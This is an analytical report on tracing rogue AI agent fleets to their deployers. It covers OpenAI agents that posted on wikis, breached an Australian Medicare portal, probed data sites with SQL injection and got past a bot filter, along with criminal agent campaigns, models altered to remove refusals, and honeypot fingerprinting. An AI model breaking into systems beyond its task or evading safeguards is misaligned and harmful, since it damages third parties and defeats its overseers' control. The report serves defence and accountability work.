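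OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack did not mention the wiki. The spokesperson said that the two incidents were unrelated and that the wiki would not have belonged in that report. This is a reasonable defence of the report, especially as the researchers also think there were two swarms, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident separately. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company had an obvious occasion to do so on 31 August, when it answered a letter from members of Congress, and that one of their questions clearly covered the incident. Mowshowitz calls the silence a cover-up, but Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was already on public websites.

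### Linking other sites to the same agents

Other investigators soon found similar posts elsewhere. *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 9 September) compared the work of six individuals and groups. All those the reporters spoke to had found more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim. The sites included other wikis, text-sharing sites, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

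The investigators mostly relied on three kinds of match. Some searched for strings of data that also appeared on DseWiki around the same time. This is the best of the three if the string is so long and odd that two unrelated people would not both write it. Others matched usernames, which is stronger evidence for a fairly distinctive name like "OAIResearchMar26" than for "OpenAIResearcher", which two strangers might both think of.

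The third kind of match was the task. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Few people would spend days on this question, so a match is some evidence of a shared deployer. But more than one company can run the same test, which makes a shared question weaker evidence than a shared string.

Software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff used the public statistics page of Vanderbilt's link shortener to connect some of the activity to the university. Agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and those requests left their queries for FBI crime data in the public log, along with somebody's access key. The key might lead to a customer account, but its owner may have had nothing to do with the agents. Fortune quotes a warning that almost anyone could obtain such keys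 and that some holders guarded them badly.

All these matches link a new site to the agents on DseWiki, and only through them to OpenAI. Suppose an investigator is 90 percent sure that the same agents used both sites, and 95 percent sure that OpenAI deployed the agents on DseWiki. From the match alone, the investigator should be only about 86 percent sure that OpenAI was behind the posts on the new site. OpenAI's confirmation removed most of the doubt about who deployed the DseWiki agents, which strengthened the attribution to OpenAI for every site with a good match. Attribution would still be less certain for a third site that matched only the new site, because either match could be wrong.

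Some investigators also traced posts to Azure addresses. This evidence helps, but it has the same weakness as on DseWiki, and an investigator who already suspects OpenAI may give it too much weight.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. Later that month, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) linked some of the activity on a web-scanning service to swarms already attributed to OpenAI.

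OpenAI could have settled many of these cases from its own logs. It told Reuters that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It did not say directly how many sites its agents had used or whether it was contacting their owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not been in touch. By then, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

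### Fake posts and the value of a date

Fake posts became a problem after 4 September. The researchers had published the agents' names and messages so that others could check their work, but this also let anyone paste a known string into another old wiki and create what looked like a new discovery. The names carried no cryptographic signature, so readers had no direct way to tell a fake from a real post.

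Publication also made the visitor log less useful. Anyone who opened DseWiki out of curiosity added an address to the log, and some of those visitors would naturally work at OpenAI or other AI companies. Von Arx and colleagues warned readers about the log and put up their own copy of the posts, with personal details removed.

Dates are the best protection against both problems. If a site's server recorded a matching post in June, a prankster could not have copied the string from a report published in September. The same post dated 6 September is very weak evidence. The researchers' downloadable data also help because they preserve what the group collected from the wikis before outsiders knew what to imitate. An investigator may not be able to rule out a fake on a text-sharing site that keeps no history or lets users change a post without recording the change.

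Site owners can trace agents better than outside researchers can because they have their own logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced on 5 October that it had searched its records for AI agents, "focusing on those operated by OpenAI". According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. It also found heavy automated traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, but no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

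The foundation published a list of the edits, so outsiders can examine that part of its case. It said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, which is a sensible level of confidence for a victim without the deployer's records. Its choice of suspect also needs some caution, because an investigator who looks mainly for OpenAI's agents is less likely to notice another company's and may attribute ambiguous traffic to OpenAI. The foundation's findings came more than four months after the May outage, when it already knew from other people's research whose agents to look for.

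## The Australian government websites and the delay in telling the victim

In September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, to say that an OpenAI agent had got into one of the agency's websites in June. The agency had not been looking for an intruder, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The agency did not have to trace the agent to its deployer, because OpenAI identified itself. But OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, at least four weeks after it had found the breach.

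### From the breach to the apology

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

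| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
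| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |
| 6 October | Kwon appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

Some accounts date three of these events a day earlier because of time zones. The breach happened on 18 June in US time, Albanese spoke in New York on 23 September, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) is dated 28 September.

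The victim and the deployer, OpenAI, first discussed the breach after 95 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the victim. The last 12 days passed after the email had arrived.

OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to give the government a full account, Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, but the account it gave after waiting was incomplete. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials. In the apology, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". The email may have meant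 only patients' credentials. If it meant all credentials, Services Australia was not told that some had been taken, which was what it most needed to know because stolen credentials should be replaced quickly.

The choice of inbox caused less delay than the public argument about it might suggest. Albanese complained that OpenAI had relied on a generic government address. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff checked the inbox once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and staff saw it at 2.12 pm on the Friday, about 36 hours later.

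The email's wording probably did more harm. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", the same term an independent researcher would use for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. Services Australia's security team treated the email as that kind of report. On the Monday, the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and the team spent that day and the next confirming the flaw existed. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not accept the offer for another week. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nothing until nine days after the email.

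OpenAI had better contacts in the Australian government than a tip-off address. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

### Searching a deployer's own records

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the breach. A run's log can contain the model's text, the commands it ran and the replies it received. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), OpenAI is working backwards month by month through 50 petabytes of data (roughly 50 million gigabytes). It is looking for runs in which a model accessed and changed a website, or did something involving passwords, API access or other sensitive credentials, and AI models do much of the searching.

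The review uses about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and costs more than US$500,000 a day, or about US$3 per GPU per hour. Computing therefore probably accounts for most of the cost. A small deployer would have far less data to search, but it might not have kept the logs.

Investigators often can't tell from the log alone whether an action was harmful. It may show that an agent opened a file at an unlisted address, but only the site's owner knows whether outsiders were supposed to see that file. OpenAI says it prefers to notify the owner in such cases if the agent's activity has exposed a possible security flaw.

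OpenAI kept finding new victims partly because its review was far from finished when it sent the first notices. On 29 September, the day of the apology, it found that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June and taken non-public historical data on bushfires. This was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. There may be other victims that the agents reached through relays. An agent that reaches a site through a screenshot or scanning service connects only to that service, so searching the log by destination would miss the real target unless the search also covered the address inside the request.

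*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI first notified organizations in cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a site. OpenAI put posts like those on DseWiki in a separate category, "agent spam". TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations had received notices by 26 September. A notice does not mean that an agent got into the recipient's systems.

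### What outside researchers could and could not link

On the day Albanese spoke, the nonprofit AI safety organization Transluce published the study of urlquery.net, a scanning service that opens web pages people submit and publishes a report on each one. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly, which left a public record of their requests.

Cable and colleagues found attempts to hack three providers of public data: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the statistics site Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. They used shared targets, tactics and timing to link the attempts on the first two to the DseWiki swarm, which OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. Thousands of the urlquery requests used an unusual technique that packed a small program into a web address. These requests targeted many of the same sources as the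 wiki agents, and the traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity.

These scans date from 20 and 21 June, a day or two after the Medicare breach, so they record neither the breach nor the failed attempt on the Institute that preceded it. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Cloudflare blocked two of the attempts on the Institute's site, and that the agents then turned to a test server and got past its bot filter. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the exploits worked. Outsiders could therefore find failed attacks that went through a public relay, but the successful attack on Medicare came to light only from OpenAI's records.

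OpenAI had judged its agents' activity at the Institute too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". If that judgement covered the attempts on urlquery, the criterion was too narrow, because a site's owner would want to know that somebody had tried to break in, even if they obtained nothing private.

Cable and colleagues did not attribute the New Mexico incident to OpenAI. On 25 and 26 May, agents tried to download a file from the library, failed, and began testing the site for weaknesses. One method was SQL injection, which means putting database commands into a request in the hope that the server will run them. The timing fits, since the wiki agents had made their first edit on 24 May, and Deutscher notes similarities with the other two attacks. But the researchers had no direct link to the known swarm, such as a long, odd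 string that also appeared on DseWiki. SQL injection is one of the most common attacks on the web, and the matching dates are weak evidence because there is so much automated traffic.

How much a missing link should lower suspicion depends on how likely investigators were to find one. Suppose an investigator starts out 50 percent confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the surviving records would give a 60 percent chance of finding a direct link when the agents were responsible, finding none should lower that confidence to about 29 percent. If the records were so patchy that the chance was only 10 percent, it should fall only to about 47 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the New Mexico case is probably closer to the second, because DseWiki had lost some of its short messages and urlquery runs private scans that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI could search its logs for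 the library's address, and urlquery may know who submitted the scans. Until one of them looks, the case is correctly described as "unattributed", which does not rule out OpenAI.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar contrast. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site through a Portuguese web archive. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and in nearly all of those the agents were looking for the answer to one question in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark published by Google. As on DseWiki, neither the shared question nor the tag is conclusive, but the June date makes a hoax unlikely.

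Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests for 1905–1911 divorce records through the same archive, and 13 of them contained attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

### Promises to the inquiry

At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use channels that reach several parts of a government. OpenAI had already acted faster on the bushfire data, telling New South Wales and the Australian Signals Directorate on 2 October, three days after finding the access, compared with at least 29 days for Medicare. A fixed deadline would let outsiders check whether OpenAI continues to notify governments quickly.

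OpenAI also promised dedicated support for the affected agencies and an Australian task force to draw recommendations from the incidents. It said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity. If so, OpenAI could notify a future victim within days, because it would not have to discover the breach in old logs.

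Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems by its models, "and we have looked". Anthropic had disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organizations, so it had reason to look carefully. The statement is reassuring only if the search was thorough, and the New South Wales case shows that a large review can miss a site for weeks. On the day of the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI knew of no further Australian cases.

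### Whom the law requires a deployer to tell

None of the laws in the table below required OpenAI to notify Services Australia. Each requires a report either from the organization that suffered the breach or from an AI developer to a regulator.

| Law or code | Who must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | An organization whose own store of personal information suffers a breach likely to cause serious harm | The privacy regulator and the people affected |
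| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The organization responsible for the infrastructure | The Australian Signals Directorate, within 12 or 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The same authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
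| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |

The Australian laws are written as if the victim is the one who knows about the intrusion. That makes sense for ordinary data theft, where the intruder is unlikely to report it, but not when the deployer is a company that finds the harm in its own logs and the victim has noticed nothing.

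The European and Californian rules do put the duty on the AI company, but a breach like this one may not be serious enough to trigger it. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reading internal files and aggregate statistics on a Medicare server very probably does not qualify. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours, but the report still goes to an authority. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident concentrates on harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The extent to which the Act covers an internal research model that acts in Australia is also doubtful. Neither law would apply to an ordinary business, like Larkfield, that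 runs agents on somebody else's model.

European data-protection law has a closer precedent. A company that processes personal data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and the client may then have to tell a regulator. But that rule depends on a business relationship, and OpenAI had none with the portal it broke into. A victim might also sue a deployer for negligently failing to tell it, but a lawsuit would come too late to help the victim replace a password in time.

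Australia's government has begun reviewing what AI companies should have to report and whether its current laws are adequate. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), this may include mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting requirement. If the new law, like those in the EU and California, requires companies to report only to a regulator, the victim will have to wait for the regulator to pass the warning on.

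## Deployers who hide: criminal and state use of agent fleets

OpenAI's own records or public confirmation established who had deployed the agents on Hugging Face, DseWiki and the Medicare portal. A deployer that fears arrest or retaliation will supply neither, so others have to find the evidence. In three campaigns disclosed between November 2025 and November 2026, it came from the model vendor's accounts or from the attackers' own systems.

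### A model vendor investigates its own customers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the attackers' use of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November.

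The operators had posed as employees of legitimate security companies, and each task they gave Claude looked harmless on its own. Their sustained pattern of activity eventually led to their detection. A vendor that reviewed requests one at a time could have missed the campaign even if it had all the evidence.

Anthropic started closer to identifying the deployer than a victim can, because it already had the customer accounts. It could close them without knowing who was behind them. It could also identify many of the targets, because the agents' tasks and results passed through its model. When an agent writes down what it is attacking, the vendor's records therefore overlap more with the victim's. But Anthropic's records were not fully reliable, because Claude sometimes fabricated results, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic had to check which intrusions had succeeded, and it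 confirmed a handful.

The attribution is much harder to assess above the account level. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the deployer was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. It names no agency, contractor or person, and does not explain how it connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Account details, payment records, connection addresses and the choice of targets could all have contributed. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold such details, since they could help the group hide better next time, but outsiders can't check the conclusion without them. Mandiant's 2013 report on Chinese espionage went further by naming an army unit.

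Anthropic also notes that it can see only the use of Claude. If the group also used another company's model, or switched to one after the bans, Anthropic's records would not show it. Anthropic has continued this kind of work, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels for the company's September 2026 misuse report. A label lets investigators track a group over time even if they never learn its name.

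### Control panels left open

Researchers found the second campaign because its operator had left the control panels open to anyone. The panels belonged to Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents and displays their progress on a web page. In September 2026, Gambit Security reported finding Cairn on a server it had recovered from criminals. Another security company, NorForge, then looked for more panels using Shodan and Censys, search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines, and found more than 20 open panels that were probably malicious (Snorre, 2026, *Inside Cairn*).

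The panels displayed targets, instructions and stolen secrets. One contained the login for the server where the attacker stored data. NorForge used the targets, language and instructions to link 14 panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects, to a single Chinese-language cluster.

*Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the campaign began on 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. NorForge published its investigation on 19 October, 24 days after the campaign began, and some victims may have learned of the attack from it. The engine maker Cummins said it was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a site run by a supplier, according to *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

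NorForge had excellent evidence of what the agents were doing and much weaker evidence of who deployed them. It identified the machines and found that most were hosted on a network belonging to Cgi Global Limited. That company should have a customer account for the panels, although the details in it may be false. NorForge has "high confidence" that the cluster is malicious, which is a much easier claim to support than an identity. Press reports describe a lone Chinese-speaking hacker, while Snorre also writes of a "group". The language does not establish a country either, and an operator can write instructions in a second language or have a model translate them.

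Investigators might get further by tracing payments. Harrison Dupré reports that each successful break-in cost about $50 in tokens, the units of text by which model vendors usually charge. The headline of iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) indicates the scale of the total. If the operator paid a vendor, that vendor has an account with several weeks of unusual activity, but if the operator used stolen access keys, the account belongs to another victim.

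This way of finding deployers is more likely to find careless ones. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the panels and assumes that state groups know how to secure them. NorForge also found open panels belonging to legitimate security testers, whose clients had hired them to attempt break-ins, so an open panel is not proof of crime.

### One operator and twelve agents

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a system of twelve agents that targeted hundreds of organizations in eleven countries. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services. Acronis could examine the whole infrastructure and recorded many cases in which agents failed or models refused the operator's requests. A victim would have seen only the agents' attempts on its own systems.

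Acronis attributes the system to a lone operator based in Taiwan. It found no clear affiliation and presumes the motive was money. Anthropic, by contrast, identified a sponsor but no individual. For a victim that wants the agents to stop, the lone operator is the deployer, and there may be no organization above that person.

| Campaign | Attributed by | Main evidence | Time taken | Level reached | Stated confidence |
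|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic, the model vendor | Activity in customer accounts | About ten days to map after detection; two months to publication | Customer accounts, and an unnamed state-sponsored group | High, for Chinese state sponsorship |
| Cairn cluster, 2026 | NorForge | Open control panels | 24 days from first attacks to publication | Machines and hosting network | High, that the cluster is malicious |
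| BOSSAI, 2026 | Acronis | The operator's own systems | "Recent weeks" of investigation | A lone operator in Taiwan | Location stated as fact; affiliation "unclear" |

### When the deployer runs its own model

When a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the text passing between the agent and the model never reaches a vendor. Vendors therefore have no logs in which to notice the pattern, search for a canary or find the names of other victims, and they have no account to close.

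An open-weight model creates this gap only when the deployer hosts it. Many companies run open-weight models as a paid service, and a deployer that uses such a service still has an account with the company.

Acronis reports that commercial models helped the BOSSAI operator build infrastructure but refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and that Chinese open models also refused hacking instructions. The operator then switched to self-hosted models altered to remove their refusals. Commercial vendors may therefore have records of the preparations and the refused requests, but not of the attacks carried out with the local models. An account that is repeatedly used to request hacking help and then stops being used could still be a useful lead.

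The self-hosted, altered models were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes, which made more work for the operator. That disadvantage should shrink as open-weight models improve.

A deployer that rents computers for its model leaves a billing record with the cloud host, even if the host never sees the model's text. Some attackers may also have avoided leaving this record. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into. Anyone who traced those agents to a customer account would find another victim, as Hugging Face would have done at Modal. Investigators would then depend on the cloud host's connection logs, which might lead only to a residential proxy.

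### Recognising the agent from its behaviour

Without any vendor's help, a victim can try to fingerprint the agents by their behaviour. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify the model and harness carrying out an attack. They treat who is behind the attack as a separate question, which they do not address.

One method uses a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders by offering something they want, such as credentials. Before granting access, the decoy requires the visitor to name its model and write a short record explaining the request. A classifier compares the record's wording with samples from known models. To identify the harness, the software that runs the agent, the decoy can leave a request unanswered and time how long the harness waits, since time limits vary between harnesses. It can also supply a fake credential and check whether the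 agent sends it back partly masked, because some harnesses hide secrets from the model.

The system identified the right model among 15 about 90 percent of the time, and the right harness among four 92 percent of the time. It probably did so well on models largely because agents often gave their own model's name. They also often gave false names, usually those of retired models, but a simple rule that ignored retired models and took the first plausible name was right in 89 percent of runs. A deployer that wants to hide can tell its agents to give false names. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models that instruction, the names became uninformative, but the agents' writing still helped identify the models.

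The decoy is useless if the agents avoid it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19 percent when it didn't.

Three other studies relied on ordinary visits to web pages. The table gives accuracy or F1, a score that counts both missed and false identifications.

| Study | What it names | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
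|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Agent software | Six agents with 30 runs each, 30 people, three crawlers | 100% | One test site, no test on later versions |
| Wang | Agent software | Seven agents with 1,000 trials each, 56 students | Nearly 100% | As low as 63% on an unfamiliar task, using behaviour alone |
| *Known By Their Actions* | Model | 14 models, 1,050 tasks across Wikipedia and Amazon | About 75% on average, 96% at best | Near chance with an unfamiliar harness |
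| Pasquini and colleagues | Model and harness | 15 models; four harnesses in a separate test | About 90% for models, 92% for harnesses | The agent has to use the decoy |

As in Fayolle and colleagues' test, the high scores depend on the right answer being among the classifier's options. With browser data added, Wang's classifier recovered most of its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, scoring at least 93 percent. But it would still assign an agent it wasn't trained on to one of its existing classes. *Known By Their Actions* tested whether a classifier could flag an unfamiliar model as unknown. The results were mostly better than chance but uneven. On three of the four sets of tasks, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training.

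Changing the harness lowered the classifier's scores more. In a test with six models, where guessing would score about 17 percent, *Known By Their Actions* reports scores of 10 to 21 percent when the classifier had trained on a different harness. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 74 and 81 percent, but a defender is unlikely to have training data from a criminal's private harness. The written records in Pasquini and colleagues' decoys are probably better evidence in that case, because the harness has less influence on a model's prose than on its clicks and timing.

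### From the software to the deployer

Even a perfect fingerprint would not identify the deployer, since other people can run the same software. A victim that recognised Cairn, for example, would have narrowed the suspects to several unrelated criminals and a number of legitimate security testers. Another harness, Hermes, was on the criminals' server that Gambit Security recovered. It also appears in a separate campaign that Pasquini and colleagues cite, where the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used those files to identify Hermes and a DeepSeek model, both of which many other people also used.

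A victim who identifies the hosted model used in an attack knows which vendor to ask. If 20,000 of that vendor's accounts use the same model and harness, the fingerprint alone gives each account a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the right one. The vendor might then use its records to narrow the list to 50 accounts by matching the times of the attack, and to one by searching those accounts' logs for the victim's name. With a self-hosted model, there may be no list of accounts to search.

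Fingerprints can also help link incidents if the combination of model and harness is rare. Suppose a deployer always uses the same combination and 2 percent of other attackers use it too. Finding it in two attacks multiplies the odds of a shared deployer by 50. If 40 percent of other attackers use it, finding it in both multiplies the odds by only 2.5. These figures are illustrative, and real deployers are less consistent. The BOSSAI operator used several models and attack platforms, so two attacks by the same person could easily have different fingerprints.

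## Mirai and the tracing of botnet operators

Investigators were tracing hostile traffic from scattered addresses long before AI agents existed. In September 2016, Mirai, a botnet of hijacked routers, cameras and video recorders around the world, forced the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline for nearly four days. Krebs on Security (2017) named two of Mirai's likely creators four months after the attack, and they and a third man pleaded guilty almost fifteen months after it. Other researchers mapped Mirai's machines in great detail without finding out who controlled them.

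### How a botnet works

A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled by a botnet operator, who infects them with malicious software and sends them orders through a control server. The Mirai botnet mostly carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send one target so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) describes how Mirai spread. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. It then tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If one worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while waiting for commands.

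A botnet operator controls the hijacked devices through a server that does not contact the target of the attack, so the target sees only the devices' addresses. Even a complete list of those addresses would lead only to the owners of cameras and routers, who are victims too.

A list of IP addresses is also a poor count of the machines, because home internet providers reassign addresses and one device can appear under several. Kimwolf, a more recent botnet, had nearly two million infected devices but used about 12 million different addresses a week, according to teiss.

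### Mapping the machines

Antonakakis and colleagues studied Mirai from July 2016 to February 2017. Their main source was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where researchers record all incoming traffic. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because each one carried the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. The two would match by chance in about one of every 4.3 billion probes. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion matching probes from 55.4 million addresses.

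The researchers estimated the number of devices by counting those scanning at the start of each hour. They found 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, a brief peak of 600,000 in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February. The peak came two months after Mirai's authors published its source code, when other people were running their own versions. The 600,000 devices therefore belonged to several competing botnets.

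The telescope data also confirmed which attacks involved Mirai. Of 12,847 addresses sampled from the attack on Krebs's site, 96 percent had also been scanning for new devices. The figure was 71 percent for an October attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, so other machines may also have taken part.

Antonakakis and colleagues next separated the botnets. They collected 1,028 samples of Mirai, partly from decoy devices they had left open to infection, and extracted the domain names of the control servers. They looked up every IP address each name had pointed to, then every other name that had used those addresses, and repeated the process. This produced 33 clusters that shared no servers or names. The largest contained 112 domain names and 92 addresses.

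Operators had added different passwords to the code's original list, so the researchers could work out which versions of the code descended from which and match some of them to clusters. Akamai, a company that protects websites, also ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the control servers' commands. The researchers attributed the attack on Krebs's site to one cluster and the attack on Dyn to another.

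They could not conclusively link the clusters to distinct operators. One person can run two sets of servers, and a group can share one.

One promising lead in the study was that Mirai's first scan, on 1 August 2016, came from an address at a hosting company called DataWagon. According to Krebs on Security, DataWagon's servers used address space claimed by ProTraf Solutions, a small DDoS-protection company whose two owners later pleaded guilty. But DataWagon could have had many customers, and only its account records could have shown which one was using that address that day.

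### Stopping an attack without a name

In late September 2016, Mirai knocked ProxyPipe, a company that protected servers for the game Minecraft, offline for most of a day. Robert Coelho, ProxyPipe's vice president, told Krebs he had used a list of the attacking addresses to trace a control server to BlazingFast, a hosting company in Ukraine.

BlazingFast did not act on Coelho's complaint, so he complained to the companies that connected it to the internet, one after another. The fifth, Telia Sonera, confirmed the report and had the server shut down. The attacks shrank to 80 gigabits per second, which ProxyPipe could handle.

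The operator, who used the name Anna-Senpai, contacted Coelho on 28 September to congratulate him. Coelho did not know who this was but later concluded that it was Paras Jha, whom he had known for more than four years and had once taught to program.

### From an alias to a person

Krebs spent hundreds of hours trying to identify the person behind the name. He began with online profiles and forum posts, then interviewed Jha's associates and companies that Mirai had attacked. The table lists the main evidence against Jha and his business partner at ProTraf, Josiah White.

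| Type of evidence | What Krebs reported | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | All six programming languages that Anna-Senpai listed on a hackers' forum were on Jha's LinkedIn page | Most are common |
| Aliases | Anna-Senpai's Gmail address was also behind a Facebook profile of a Rutgers University computer engineering student; Jha was a student there | Anyone can invent a profile |
| Business motive | ProTraf competed with ProxyPipe and gained customers when attacks took ProxyPipe offline | Other competitors could also gain |
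| Inside knowledge | Mirai attacked a hosting company at a hidden address that ProTraf knew from earlier work for it | The source was anonymous |
| Domain registration | Anna-Senpai published Mirai's code on a domain from a registrar that, according to a former colleague of Jha's, only five people knew about | That leaves five people |
| Confession | The same colleague said Jha had admitted creating Mirai | Jha denied it |

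The hidden address and the obscure registrar are much stronger evidence than the programming languages, because few people could have known about either. The business motive first gave Krebs a reason to look at ProTraf. None of these clues came from analysing the hijacked devices.

An anonymous post claimed that one of Anna-Senpai's aliases belonged to somebody in Turkey, and gave an address and phone number. Krebs found the same details in a 2013 post about "LiteSpeed", an alias White had acknowledged using. The reused details made the Turkish lead look fake and gave Krebs another possible connection to ProTraf.

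Jha said there were not enough facts to point definitively at him. On the published evidence, a court might well have agreed.

### The FBI case

The FBI had not noticed Mirai's operators before the attack on Krebs's site. In a 2019 talk covered by TechTarget's *FBI*, Special Agent Elliott Peterson said Krebs had allowed Google, which was by then protecting the site, to share the attack data. Several of the attacking addresses were in Alaska, so the FBI's Anchorage office took the case, although the addresses did not identify the operators.

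Peterson said the operators had mostly hidden their identities very well, but had underestimated what the metadata around their anonymous accounts could reveal. They had also bragged to friends. Jha acknowledged to Krebs that an FBI agent had contacted him, and the former colleague said this had happened by November 2016. The FBI had probably found Jha before Krebs published his name.

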